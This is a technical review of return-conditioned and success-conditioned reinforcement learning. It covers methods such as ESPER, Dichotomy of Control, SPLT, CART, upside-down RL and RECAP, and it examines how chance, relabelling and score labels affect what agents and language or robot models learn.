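Dichotomy of Control, a method by Yang and colleagues, gives the policy a learned code, z, instead of a return. The code is a list of numbers that summarises the next 20 steps of a recorded episode. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the history, the state and z.

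Left to itself, z would store everything useful about the future, including the luck. An existing remedy limits how much information z can hold in total. Yang and colleagues point out that this is a bad trade, because a strict limit also removes information about the agent's actions and a loose one lets luck back in. Their own constraint targets luck alone:

MI(reward ; z | history, state, action) = 0

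MI(next state ; z | history, state, action) = 0

MI stands for *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Under the constraint, once the history, state and action are known, also knowing z does not improve a prediction of the reward or the next state. This is the condition from the achievability theorem, extended to rewards.

Training can only approximate it. A further network takes z as an input and learns to distinguish the reward and next state that occurred from others drawn at random from the data, while the training objective penalises z for helping the network do so. This makes training adversarial, as in ESPER.

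At run time the user does not enter a target at all:

1. A network trained for the purpose proposes many codes that are plausible for the starting state.
2. A value function estimates the average return that goes with each code.
3. The policy acts on the code with the highest estimate.

A user who wanted a weaker agent could presumably choose a code with a lower estimate, but the experiments only used the highest.

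Yang and colleagues prove that for every code z that occurs in the data, the estimated return equals the average return the policy achieves when given z. If z carries no information about chance, then chance events in the episodes with that z happened as often as they do in reality. The policy copies the actions from those episodes, so running it reproduces the same mixture of episodes, with the same average return.

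The proof assumes that the constraint holds exactly, that the networks are perfect, and that chance events are as likely in the data as in the environment. The last assumption fails in the box game from the previous section, because the expert always found the prize. The recordings therefore contain no variation that ESPER or Dichotomy of Control could detect, and both would give the label 1 to behaviour that averages 0 when the agent lacks the expert's knowledge.

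The experiments covered three kinds of task, with five runs each. The first kind was the two-action problem from the previous section, in which return conditioning wins only half its episodes, and milder versions of that problem. With 1,000 samples, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score in every version.

The second was FrozenLake, a small grid on which the agent slips sideways with some probability. The recordings were 100 episodes by a trained agent, with some of its moves replaced by random ones. With 30% of the moves replaced, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning.

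The third consisted of simulated robots with random noise added to their actions and an ant maze with noise added to its rewards. Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer there too, most clearly on harder robots such as Humanoid. The method that limits total information also helped, so the more precise constraint accounts for only part of the gain.

### The average result of a kind of behaviour

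After these fixes, the number stands for the average return of a kind of behaviour found in the data. In the game 2048, a target of 0.8 means play that wins four games in five, although no single game returns 0.8.

Yang and colleagues' counterexample to an early version of ESPER's theorem shows that a policy can match a cluster's average return without reproducing its individual episodes. Suppose an episode has two steps, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each, and one cluster holds the episodes (0, 0) and (1, 1). A policy without memory then chooses each action half the time at both steps, so half of its episodes are (0, 1) or (1, 0), which the cluster does not contain. The early theorem ruled this out, and Paster and colleagues corrected it to require a policy with memory. If choosing 1 always gives a reward of 1, the cluster's episodes return 0 and 2, and the cluster and the policy without memory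 still both average 1. Yang and colleagues prove that these averages always match when rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action.

An accurate label can still be useless for steering behaviour. If a single cluster held all the gambling episodes, its label would be −2.17, and an agent asked for −2.17 would achieve it by cloning the data. If one cluster held a1 and a2, its label would be −0.75, which is also accurate, but no target would produce an agent that always takes a2. The labels depend on how finely the method groups behaviour, and Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the same recordings can be grouped in many ways.

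The number also cannot exceed the average return of the best kind of behaviour in the data. In the stitching example, both recorded kinds of behaviour return 1, so no label of 2 exists, although "a, then d" would earn 2. Yang and colleagues say that their method does not solve stitching. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) addresses stitching by using the highest recorded return-to-go from each state as the label, but that return may be due to luck.

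Yang and colleagues object that ESPER's number can also fail to distinguish different behaviours that have the same average. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, with equal results. Both groups get the same label, and a policy that predicts a continuous steering angle by squared error would aim for the middle. A code can distinguish the two. They also object that ESPER ignores random rewards. Its theory does, but the clustering network in the published pseudocode takes only states and actions as input, so pure reward noise cannot directly affect the clusters.

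### Checking each action against a critic

The Critic-Guided Decision Transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the user's target and the ordinary labels, and adds a check. It first trains a critic to predict the returns that follow an action, as a mean μ and a spread σ (the standard deviation). The policy then trains on two errors at once. One is the usual error in predicting the recorded action. The other takes the action the policy proposes for a target R and penalises the square of

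(R − μ) / σ

so that the action's expected return should match the target. A setting makes falling short of the target cost more or less than exceeding it. The weight of the second error grows steadily during training.

Dividing by σ can make the check favour a long shot over a sure action with a higher mean. Take the earlier choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a sure 10, which Wang and colleagues also use. The long shot has a mean of 1 and a spread of about 10, so for a target of 100 its penalty term is about 99 / 10, or 10. The sure action has a mean of 10 but almost no spread, so its term is 90 divided by nearly zero, which is enormous. If the critic has learned the true values, the check therefore favours the long shot, and so does the imitation error. The user must still know which target is realistic.

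Their test with chance events could not reveal this, because it used the same two-action problem as Yang and colleagues, in which both actions have the same spread. On this problem, the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer came close to the best possible score, and ordinary Decision Transformer did not.

On the nine D4RL robot datasets, the average top score rose from 77.7 to 82.4, with more than two thirds of the gain from Hopper with medium recordings. Wang and colleagues chose the settings for each dataset by testing them in the environment, which inflates the scores of both methods, and those of the new one more because it has more settings. They also set targets from 0% to 100% of the usual target in steps of 20%. The new method's returns followed these targets more closely than Decision Transformer's did, especially on the medium and medium-expert recordings. These robots are deterministic,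 so the improvement there does not come from handling randomness better.

### Preparing for the worst case

An average is a poor guide when a bad outcome is very costly. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, had self-driving cars in mind. Their method, SPLT (SeParated Latent Trajectory Transformer), trains one transformer to model what the agent might do and another to model how the world might respond. Each takes a short code as input, with at most 16 possible values. At every step the method works as follows:

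1. Predict the next stretch of driving for each combination of a behaviour code and a world code, at most 256 in all.
2. For each behaviour, find the lowest predicted return over all the world codes.
3. Choose the behaviour whose lowest return is highest, carry out its first action, and start again.

The user enters no number. The quantity that guides the agent is the worst predicted result of a behaviour.

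In a simple test, a car follows another that brakes hard in half of the trials and speeds up in the other half. Villaflor and colleagues gave Decision Transformer three different targets:

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best recorded driver | 68.9 | 100% |
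| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best recorded driver | 78.6 | 100% |

With the highest target, the car crashed whenever the car in front braked, and with the lower target it was too cautious when the road was clear. The best achievable return depends on what the other car does, so no fixed target suits both cases.

The advantage shrank in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. On routes through an unfamiliar town, SPLT succeeded 96.3% of the time, Decision Transformer with a tuned target 96.0%, and implicit Q-learning 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer had the highest average driving score, 70.4 against 68.5 for SPLT, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Tuning the target required trial runs in the simulator.

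Yang and colleagues argue that SPLT only moves the problem into its behaviour code. The code summarises a recorded stretch of driving, including how the other cars moved, and nothing removes that information. A code for driving on at full speed may therefore also encode that the car in front did not brake. Considering the worst case over the world codes should guard against some of this.

### When the luck is a weak opponent

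Games raise a further problem, because the agent may later meet a stronger opponent than the one in the data. The opponent's replies then occur with different probabilities than in the data, which breaks the assumption behind Dichotomy of Control and ESPER. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) gives a small game in which the opponent replies after seeing the agent's move. Both players move at random in the data. Either of two opening moves, a0 and a1, can lead to the highest return, 6, if the opponent replies badly, so return conditioning does not distinguish between them. Labels like ESPER's rank a0 higher because its average return is higher. But against the best reply a0 returns 0 and a1 returns 1, so a careful player would choose a1.

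Their method relabels each action with its *minimax* return, the result if the opponent makes the most damaging reply found in the data and the agent then plays as well as the data allow. Two networks learn these values alternately by expectile regression, one leaning towards the lowest value and the other towards the highest. A Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels. The target return now stands for what the agent can guarantee, so an agent asked for 1 may earn more against a weak opponent.

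Tang and colleagues report that the method found the safest strategy in small games when the data covered every line of play. In a longer game, and on simulated robots with an adversary disturbing their actions, it achieved higher worst-case returns than other Decision Transformer variants.

This repair can make the label depend on luck again. The network that leans towards the highest value does so over all the outcomes in the data, including those caused by random changes of state. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* gives an example in which the agent can take a sure 8 or enter a game against the opponent. The opponent's best reply leads to a state worth 5 with 90% probability and to one worth 15 with 10% probability, for an average of 6. The 2024 method is liable to label this option 15. The newer method, CART (Conservative Adversarially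 Robust Decision Transformer), first averages over the random next states and then takes the reply that is worst for the agent, so the label is 6 and the agent takes the 8. CART had the highest worst-case return across five small artificial games, each with 100,000 episodes of random play. The paper does not test it on a large game.

### What the repairs cost

Return-conditioned methods became popular because they needed only one network and ordinary supervised learning. The repairs add back much of what they had left out:

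| Method | What guides the agent | Extra networks |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER | Average return of a cluster | Clustering network; predictors of actions, next states and returns |
| Dichotomy of Control | Code with the highest estimated return | Encoder, outcome scorer, proposer of codes, value function |
| Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | User's target, checked against expected returns | Critic |
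| SPLT | Best worst case over predicted futures | World model, encoders for behaviour and world |
| Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer | Return guaranteed against recorded replies | Two value estimators |
| CART | The same, averaged over chance | Three value estimators |

The computing time is modest, at about an hour per run on one graphics processor for ESPER, and reliability is the bigger concern. Paster and colleagues say that ESPER may fail where a reasonably good model of the environment's dynamics cannot be learned. The clustering network removes information about luck only when the transition predictor has learned to use it. If the predictor is too weak, for example because the states are complex images, that information can stay in the clusters without raising the loss. The scoring network in Dichotomy of Control has the same weakness. Adversarial training is also sensitive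 to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs may produce different clusters.

Since the repairs estimate values anyway, one could use a value-based method directly. In the gambling example, ESPER's labels equal the estimates of a value function, and conservative Q-learning solves the task just as well. Implicit Q-learning beat SPLT on the unfamiliar town routes. The best reason to use a repair is to control how well the agent performs. Conservative Q-learning produces an agent that tries to score as high as possible, whereas ESPER's agent can also lose at Connect Four when asked to. ESPER also scored higher than conservative Q-learning on two of the three tasks, but Paster and colleagues designed those tasks.

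Independent tests of these methods appear to be few and small. Wang and colleagues ran Dichotomy of Control with 10,000 samples on the two-action problem, the simplest of its original tests, and confirmed that it comes close to the best possible score. Tang and colleagues found that labels of ESPER's kind lead to the wrong move in their game, but ESPER was not meant for an opponent who changes. Both groups were proposing a rival method. The comparison between CART and the 2024 method is not independent, because their papers share a lead author. The evidence for SPLT and the Critic-Guided Decision Transformer comes mainly from the papers that introduced them. In 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still listed luck among the fundamental limitations of Decision Transformer that value-based methods do not share.

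## What does conditioning on success optimise, and does repeating it reach the best policy?

The simplest return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Asking for a return of 1 then means imitating only the episodes that succeeded, which Russo (2026) calls *success conditioning* in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Russo shows that the resulting policy improves on the behaviour policy as much as possible while staying close to it. When chance plays a part, this isn't generally the best policy.

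### The problem that imitating success solves

Let β be the behaviour policy, as before. Write V(s) for the probability that it succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) for the probability that it succeeds after taking action a there. With returns of 0 and 1, the formula for the trained policy becomes

π⁺(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Recall the good action that wins 90% of the time but that the behaviour policy takes in only 10% of episodes, and the bad action with the reverse figures. Conditioning on success makes the agent take each half the time and raises its wins from 18% to 50%. One can measure this change in three ways:

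- *Relative improvement* is the gain in success probability divided by the old success probability. Here it is (0.50 − 0.18) / 0.18 = 1.78. In longer episodes, the gain is the one from following the new policy for a single step and the old one afterwards.
- *Chi-squared divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. For each action, square the change in its probability and divide by the old probability, then add up the results. Here it is 0.4² / 0.1 + 0.4² / 0.9 = 1.78.
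- *Action-influence* measures how much success depends on which action the behaviour policy happens to take. It is the variance of Q over those actions, divided by V². Here it is 0.0576 / 0.0324 = 1.78.

Russo proves that the three are equal at every state, with or without chance in the environment.

Success conditioning solves a *trust-region* problem. Trust-region methods improve a policy by maximising an estimate of the gain, and they limit how far the policy may move because the estimate assumes that the agent keeps visiting the same states. Success conditioning maximises the same estimate, subject to the limit that the chi-squared divergence, summed over the states in successful episodes, may not exceed the total action-influence in those states. The data determine this limit, whereas in other trust-region methods the user sets it.

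In the proof, the estimated gain is a sum of products, each multiplying the relative change in an action's probability, π/β − 1, by the action's relative advantage, Q/V − 1. For a given total amount of change, this sum is largest when the changes are proportional to the advantages. The formula for π⁺ meets this condition because it makes them equal.

The method is therefore cautious. Since Q is at most 1, it can raise an action's probability by at most a factor of 1/V. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, even an action that always succeeds can at most double in probability. Limits on chi-squared divergence generally restrict how much more likely rare actions can become. With a limit of 1, an action that the behaviour policy takes once in 10,000 steps can reach a probability of about 1%. With the same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some related methods use, it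 could reach about 16%.

### Why the exact update cannot make the policy worse

The new policy weights each action's old probability by Q, so its average Q in a state is the old average of Q² divided by the old average of Q. An average of squares is never below the square of the average, so the new average is at least the old one, V. An agent that takes one step with the new policy and then follows the old one therefore succeeds at least as often as before. The same argument applies in the next state, so two steps with the new policy are at least as good as one, and so on to the end of the episode.

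Russo states that the overall success rate strictly rises, but the proof shows only that it doesn't fall. If the behaviour policy always takes the same action in each state, the new policy is identical to it, so the success rate stays the same.

The update can also be nearly useless. Suppose one action (an *arm*, as on a slot machine) succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time. It succeeds in 50% of its episodes. Of those successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so these are the new probabilities, and the success rate becomes

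0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

One round raises the base of 0.5 by 0.00005, which is 1% of the gap to the 0.505 that always taking the better arm would give. The relative gain is 0.0001, which equals the action-influence.

A trained network could easily lose a gain this small. Russo shows that, in a deterministic environment or a single choice like this one, the network's success rate differs from the exact policy's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the amount by which the network's prediction error on successful episodes exceeds the lowest possible. For this bound to guarantee any gain, Δ would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹.

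### Turning a graded return into success or failure

In most tasks, returns can take many values. Russo converts them into success labels in a way that preserves the guarantee. The method scales returns to between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. An episode with a scaled return of 0.8 is labelled a success 80% of the time. A policy's success rate then equals its average scaled return, so a policy that succeeds more often also has a higher average return. Russo calls these labels *faithful*.

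In practice people usually count an episode as a success if its return is above a threshold, or equal to a target. Russo calls such a criterion a *proxy*, and compares it with the faithful labels at each state:

gain with the proxy / gain with faithful labels = √(proxy action-influence / faithful action-influence) × correlation

Both gains are increases in the true average return from one step of the new policy. The correlation is between each action's quality under the proxy and its true quality, across the actions the behaviour policy takes. A proxy therefore helps if it separates the actions more sharply than the faithful labels do and still ranks them in much the same order.

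The three-action gamble from the section on luck shows both effects. Action a0 pays 5 or −15, a1 pays 1 or −6, a2 always pays 1, and the behaviour policy takes each a third of the time, for an average return of −2.17. The formula gives these results:

| What counts as success | Action-influence | Correlation | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 0.04 | 1.00 | +0.47 |
| A return of at least 1 | 0.13 | 0.91 | +0.79 |
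| A return of exactly 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 (rounded) | +2.00 |
| A return of exactly 5 | 2.00 | −0.81 | −2.83 |

The last row shows the agent that always gambles. Its result doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, because returns of 5, which counted as success, rose from one episode in six to one in two. The average return is a different quantity from this success rate.

Russo suggests estimating a policy's relative improvement without running the new policy, by comparing the old and new policies' action probabilities at states from successful episodes. This works because the policy's movement equals its relative improvement. But the test measures improvement only on the criterion used to label episodes as successes, and in the table the agent that asked for 5 moved furthest and lost the most.

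### How high should the threshold be?

Russo's larger example has 100 arms that give rewards between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9, with rewards close to that value. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or near 1, with some arms more extreme than others. The behaviour policy chooses each arm equally often and averages 0.504.

Faithful labels raise the special arm's probability from 1% to 1.8% and the average to about 0.507. A threshold of 0.8 does better. The special arm exceeds it 92% of the time, against about 30% for an ordinary arm of middling volatility, so the special arm's probability rises to about 3% and the average to about 0.512. A threshold of 0.99 does worse than no update. The special arm exceeds it only 1.5% of the time, against more than 6% for the ordinary arms, so its probability drops to about 0.2% and the average to about 0.501. Among the ordinary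 arms, the most volatile gain the most.

The loss is small only because no arm averages less than 0.5. If the volatile arms had low averages, as a0 does in the gamble, the loss from a very high threshold would be much larger. Russo finds that a moderately high threshold can beat the faithful labels. But how high it can safely be set depends on how widely each arm's rewards vary, and a user who knew that would hardly need the threshold.

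### Repeating the update for a single criterion

If one round gains little, an obvious remedy is to run the new policy, collect fresh episodes, keep the successes and train again. In a task with a single decision, each round multiplies every action's probability by its success rate and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the two arms above, the odds of the better arm over the worse one start at 1 and grow by the same factor each time:

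odds after n rounds = (0.505 / 0.495)ⁿ ≈ 1.0202ⁿ

The better arm's odds reach 99 to 1 after n = ln 99 / ln 1.0202 ≈ 4.595 / 0.0200 ≈ 230 rounds. The success rate is then 0.5049. A value-based method would estimate the two success rates from one large batch of episodes and pick the better arm.

The process is slow, but it approaches the best action as long as the behaviour policy sometimes took it. Russo's theorem implies that no round makes the policy worse in longer tasks either, but he leaves open whether repetition reaches the best policy in those tasks. The method has no built-in exploration, so the policy may settle on a single action too early. With a finite sample, it may permanently drop an action that happens not to appear in any successful episode.

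Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, cite a proof that *reward-weighted regression*, an older method with the same update, converges to the best policy. The proof assumes positive rewards, but they consider the extension to zero rewards straightforward. Russo also shows that taking only one small training step before collecting fresh episodes gives REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Success conditioning instead takes many training steps on the same batch.

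### Repeating the update for many goals

Upside-down reinforcement learning also alternates between acting and training, but its agent learns to follow many different commands. *Goal-conditioned supervised learning* is a simpler related method where each command specifies a state to reach in a fixed number of steps. Training again labels the agent's behaviour in hindsight, here with the state it reached.

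Ghosh and colleagues, who introduced this method, proved that it optimises a lower bound on the probability of reaching the commanded goal, meaning a value that the probability never falls below. Raising the bound guarantees an improvement only if the bound is close to the true probability. Otherwise, the probability can fall while the bound rises. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) note that there are only limited guarantees of how close the two are.

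*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) disproved the hope, raised by this result, that such methods always converge to the best policy. Its counterexample is a one-step task. The agent starts in state 0 and receives a random command to end in state 0 or state 1. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1, each with probability α, and otherwise the agent ends in the other state. The best policy takes the action with the same number as the goal and succeeds with probability α.

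Take α = 0.6 and start with the best policy. In 100 episodes, the typical results are these:

| Commanded goal | Action taken | Ended in state 0 | Ended in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| State 1 | 1 | 20 | 30 |

Relabelling ignores the first column. Of the 50 episodes that ended in state 0, 30 began with action 0 and 20 with action 1, so the new policy for state 0 takes action 0 only 60% of the time. After one round of training, the success rate falls from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and neither more rounds nor more data would restore it. Over both goals together, the agent still takes each action half the time, so the next batch has the same proportions. An agent that starts by acting at random improves from 50% to 52% and then also stays there. Štrupl and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 episodes per round.

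They also prove, more generally, that the relabelled policies cannot converge to the best ones if, in some state with one step left, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching each goal.

### Why relabelling loses what the agent knew

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the loss by splitting each round into two steps:

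1. *Averaging.* Pool the episodes from all commands. The pooled data come from the average of the agent's policies for the different goals, weighted by how often the agent was in that state while pursuing each goal.
2. *Improvement.* For each goal, multiply the average policy's action probabilities by how often each action led to that goal.

The second step is success conditioning, and Russo's guarantee applies to it. In the example, this step raises the probability of reaching state 0 from 50% under the average policy to 52%. But the first step, which replaced the agent's existing policy for that goal with the average policy, had lowered the probability by 10 percentage points, so the two steps together make the agent worse at reaching state 0.

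The two results are therefore compatible. Russo's guarantee compares the new policy with whatever policy produced the data. If the agent pursued one criterion throughout, that policy is its own previous one, so no round can make it worse. If it pursued several goals and training pooled the episodes, the guarantee does not cover its previous skill at each goal. Decision Transformer avoids this problem because it is trained once on fixed recordings, so it has no earlier policy for each target that training could make worse.

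The remedy that follows is to train each command only on episodes in which the agent received that command and fulfilled it. In the example with α = 0.6, the results compare as follows:

| Episodes imitated for a goal | Starting at random (50%) | Starting with the best policy (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| All that reached the goal | 52%, then no change | 52%, then no change |
| Only those that also had it as their command | 52%, then rising towards 60% | 60% throughout |

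If the policy starts at random, the second rule multiplies the odds of the right action by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 each round, and the odds pass 99 to 1 after 12 rounds. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that this rule turns upside-down reinforcement learning into reward-weighted regression for each command. Learning is slower because the rule discards every episode that missed its command.

Their analysis also helps explain why upside-down reinforcement learning worked in practice. Its agent stores its best episodes and takes its commands from them. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the store fills with episodes in which the agent was commanded to get a return of 1 and did, and the method becomes reward-weighted regression. But if high returns are rare and attempts at them often end badly, the same store can make the agent worse by steering it away from moderate returns it could reach reliably.

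### Dividing out the average

Eysenbach and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the relabelled episodes. They train the usual goal-conditioned policy and a second network that predicts actions without a goal, which recovers the average policy. The ratio of the goal-conditioned policy to the average policy measures how much each action helps with the goal. The new policy is the agent's *previous* policy for that goal multiplied by this ratio, which cancels the averaging. In the example, an agent that starts with the best policy keeps it.

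Their proof of convergence also requires discarding episodes that the policy for the relabelled goal would have been much more or much less likely to produce, a step their experiments left out. In one experiment, an agent on a grid was commanded to go to one place nine times as often as to another. Ordinary relabelling learned a near-optimal route only to the more common goal, because the average policy mostly headed there. The corrected version learned near-optimal routes to both.

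On the benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues, which includes pushing an object, opening a door and landing a spacecraft, the correction produced a median improvement of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues changed the tasks so that the recorded actions were mostly poor, and 62% when they narrowed the range of goals. Averaging therefore does little harm when actions and goals are evenly spread, and Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the standard benchmarks were easy by accident. Averaging does the most harm when different goals need different actions in the same states. When the goals need similar actions, pooling their data can even help, because there is more of it for each goal.

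### When the environment is almost deterministic

Without chance, relabelling is harmless in the one-step task. If α is 1, every episode that ended in state 0 began with action 0, and one round produces the best policy from any start that sometimes takes each action. With a little chance, the loss is small. The formula α² + (1 − α)² gives the success rate after repeated training:

| α | Best policy | Relabelled training |
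|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |

Štrupl and colleagues (2025) prove that much of this pattern is general. In a deterministic environment, repeated upside-down reinforcement learning converges to the best policy. After any finite number of rounds, the probability of fulfilling commands varies continuously with the amount of randomness added to such an environment, so a small enough amount lowers it only slightly. This is a firmer basis for the good results on simulated robots than the lower bound was.

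For training that continues indefinitely, the proof of continuity covers only special cases, such as when the deterministic environment has a single best policy. Continuity is proved without such conditions for a version that mixes a little randomness into the policy's actions after every round. This version resembles Online Decision Transformer, which continues to train a Decision Transformer on its own new episodes and rewards it for varied actions.

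They also find that, from the second round onwards, a slight change in the environment can make the learned action probabilities jump, even where the success rate doesn't. In some environments that already contain chance, a slight change can make the success rate jump too. All of these results assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and a policy that fits the data perfectly.

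## Does conditioning on a quality score steer large language and robot models?

Large language models already learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, so return conditioning needs little change to their training. A person or a program scores each recorded text. The score goes into the input as a label, and the model learns to predict the text that received it. At run time the user supplies the best label. Robot models use the same method with recorded movements in place of text.

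### Where chance remains in text

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The next state is the old text with that token added. Russo therefore treats text generation as a deterministic environment, where imitating successes doesn't mean copying actions that succeeded through luck in the environment. The reward is usually a single score for the whole text, given at the end, so the return-to-go stays the same from the first token to the last.

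This holds only while the model writes alone. In a conversation, the model does not choose the other person's replies, which are part of the environment.

A grader's random errors can also act like luck. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are good, and the grader approves each good reply with 90% probability and each bad one with 20% probability. Out of 100 replies, it approves 9 good and 18 bad ones on average, so a model that imitates the approved replies writes good ones a third of the time. The grader then approves 43% of that model's output, although the user asked for approval every time. If the grader instead always approved the same bad replies, it would approve everything the model wrote, but two thirds of it would still be bad.

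### Labelled replies in customer service

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, applied Decision Transformer to conversations between customers and agents. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a base model to imitate the human agents' replies.
2. Let the base model write replies of its own. Give each a score of 1 if an automatic measure finds its meaning close enough to the human's reply, and 0 otherwise.
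3. Fine-tune the model on these replies, with a token for the score as an extra input.
4. At run time, supply the token for 1.

If the scores were graded, the method would sort them into bins, give each bin a token and request the top bin. The experiments used only two scores.

The table shows the share of replies that reached the similarity threshold. The model had 82 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was fine-tuned on 80% of the generated data.

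| Method | Retail support | Travel and restaurants | Cinema tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6% | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all replies | 28.5% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned on successful replies only | 30.7% | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuned with score labels | 32.1% | 17.1% | 46.0% |

The label added between 1.4 and 4.5 percentage points to the base model's score, but discarding the failures gave most of the same gain. The label helped more with only 20% of the data, beating filtering by 0.5 to 2.0 points, though on cinema tickets both methods did worse than the base model. Human raters scored replies to 100 examples from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human reply, giving the labelled model 2.36, the filtered model 2.27 and the base model 1.98. Sodhi and colleagues tested each method against the base model, and both beat it, but they report no such test between the two methods.

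Return coverage is still a concern, and Sodhi and colleagues note that the data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

Luck may matter here too, even though the text is deterministic. Sodhi and colleagues mention that the human agent sometimes knew things the model could not, such as the name of a restaurant. A generated reply that guessed the right name would score higher than one that sensibly left it out. Conditioning on a score of 1 could therefore teach the model to guess names, much as imitating the expert in the box game teaches an agent to open boxes at random. Sodhi and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

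### Repeating the process, and using several scores

Quark, a 2022 method by Lu and colleagues, adds repeated rounds of training. In each round, it sorts texts into bins by score, trains the model on the texts labelled with their bins, then has the improved model write new ones. The method was used to control qualities such as toxicity and sentiment. Sodhi and colleagues built their own version for the retail support data and found that, by the fifth round, it did better than training on a fixed set of replies. They expect the benefit to depend on how often the base model already writes good replies.

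Other designs from the same period added labels at a different stage of training or used more of them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) put tokens marking good and bad text into a model's initial training. *SteerLM* (2023) and *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) condition on several scores at once, so a user can ask for more of one quality and less of another. A model that accepts a graded score may still produce output that does not match it, as Decision Transformer's results on the medium robot recordings showed.

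By 2026, the common practice was to train on high-scoring answers without labelling them with their scores. Russo describes fine-tuning a model on its own high-scoring answers as a core part of training language models after the initial stage, and cites DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a large system that uses the method. This suits developers who only want the best answers, but the model has no score input that a user could change to get a weaker answer.

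### How a robot's movements get their labels

Chance matters again with robots, because cloth slips and cardboard sticks together. Their tasks also take minutes, so one score for a whole attempt is a poor measure of any single movement. In *π*0.6*, the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) describes a robot that grips part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and fails only later, when it tries to insert the part. A useful label has to mark the grip, rather than the failed insertion, as the mistake.

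The company's method, RECAP, therefore labels short stretches of movement by their *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the behaviour policy would do on average from the same state. It trains a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, the company's technical paper, describe the procedure:

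1. The robot attempts a task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and may take control to correct a mistake.
2. Every step has a reward of −1, and a failure adds a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the return-to-go is therefore minus the number of steps left.
3. A value function, which is a smaller vision-language model, learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction.
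4. The advantage of a step is the reward over the next 50 steps (about a second), plus the predicted return at the end of them, minus the predicted return at the start.
5. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
6. The model learns to imitate all the recorded movements, given these labels. At run time, the program supplies the positive one.

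Suppose the value function predicts 400 steps to success, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, which is positive because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the later prediction were 380 steps, the advantage would be −30.

Since the value function averages over what usually happens next, the label includes only the luck of that one second, a large improvement on labelling with the whole return. In the initial training on many tasks, however, Amin and colleagues save computation by subtracting the prediction from the actual return of the whole episode. They acknowledge that this makes the estimates noisier, since the label again includes all the later luck.

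### Why only two labels?

Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, point out that asking for an exact advantage, like asking for an exact target return, rules out better actions, and that the requested value can be too high. With only two labels, positive and negative, every action whose advantage is above a threshold counts as positive, and the best label always occurs in the data.

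Amin and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A policy that raises the probability of actions more likely to count as improvements is guaranteed to improve on the policy that produced the data. The threshold sets how selective the label is. In initial training, about 30% of the demonstration data was labelled positive. For later training on single tasks, the figure was usually about 40%, but they lowered it to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow.

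As with success conditioning, this limits how far the label can change the policy. In a state where 30% of the recorded actions are positive, an action can become at most about 3.3 times as likely, and where 10% are positive, at most ten times. The label raises the probability of an excellent action by no larger a factor than that of one that barely passes the threshold. If the label depended only on the state and the action, a perfectly trained policy would be identical to one that cloned only the positive actions. Physical Intelligence keeps the negative examples because models generalise better from more data, which was also the argument for labels over filtering in dialogue.

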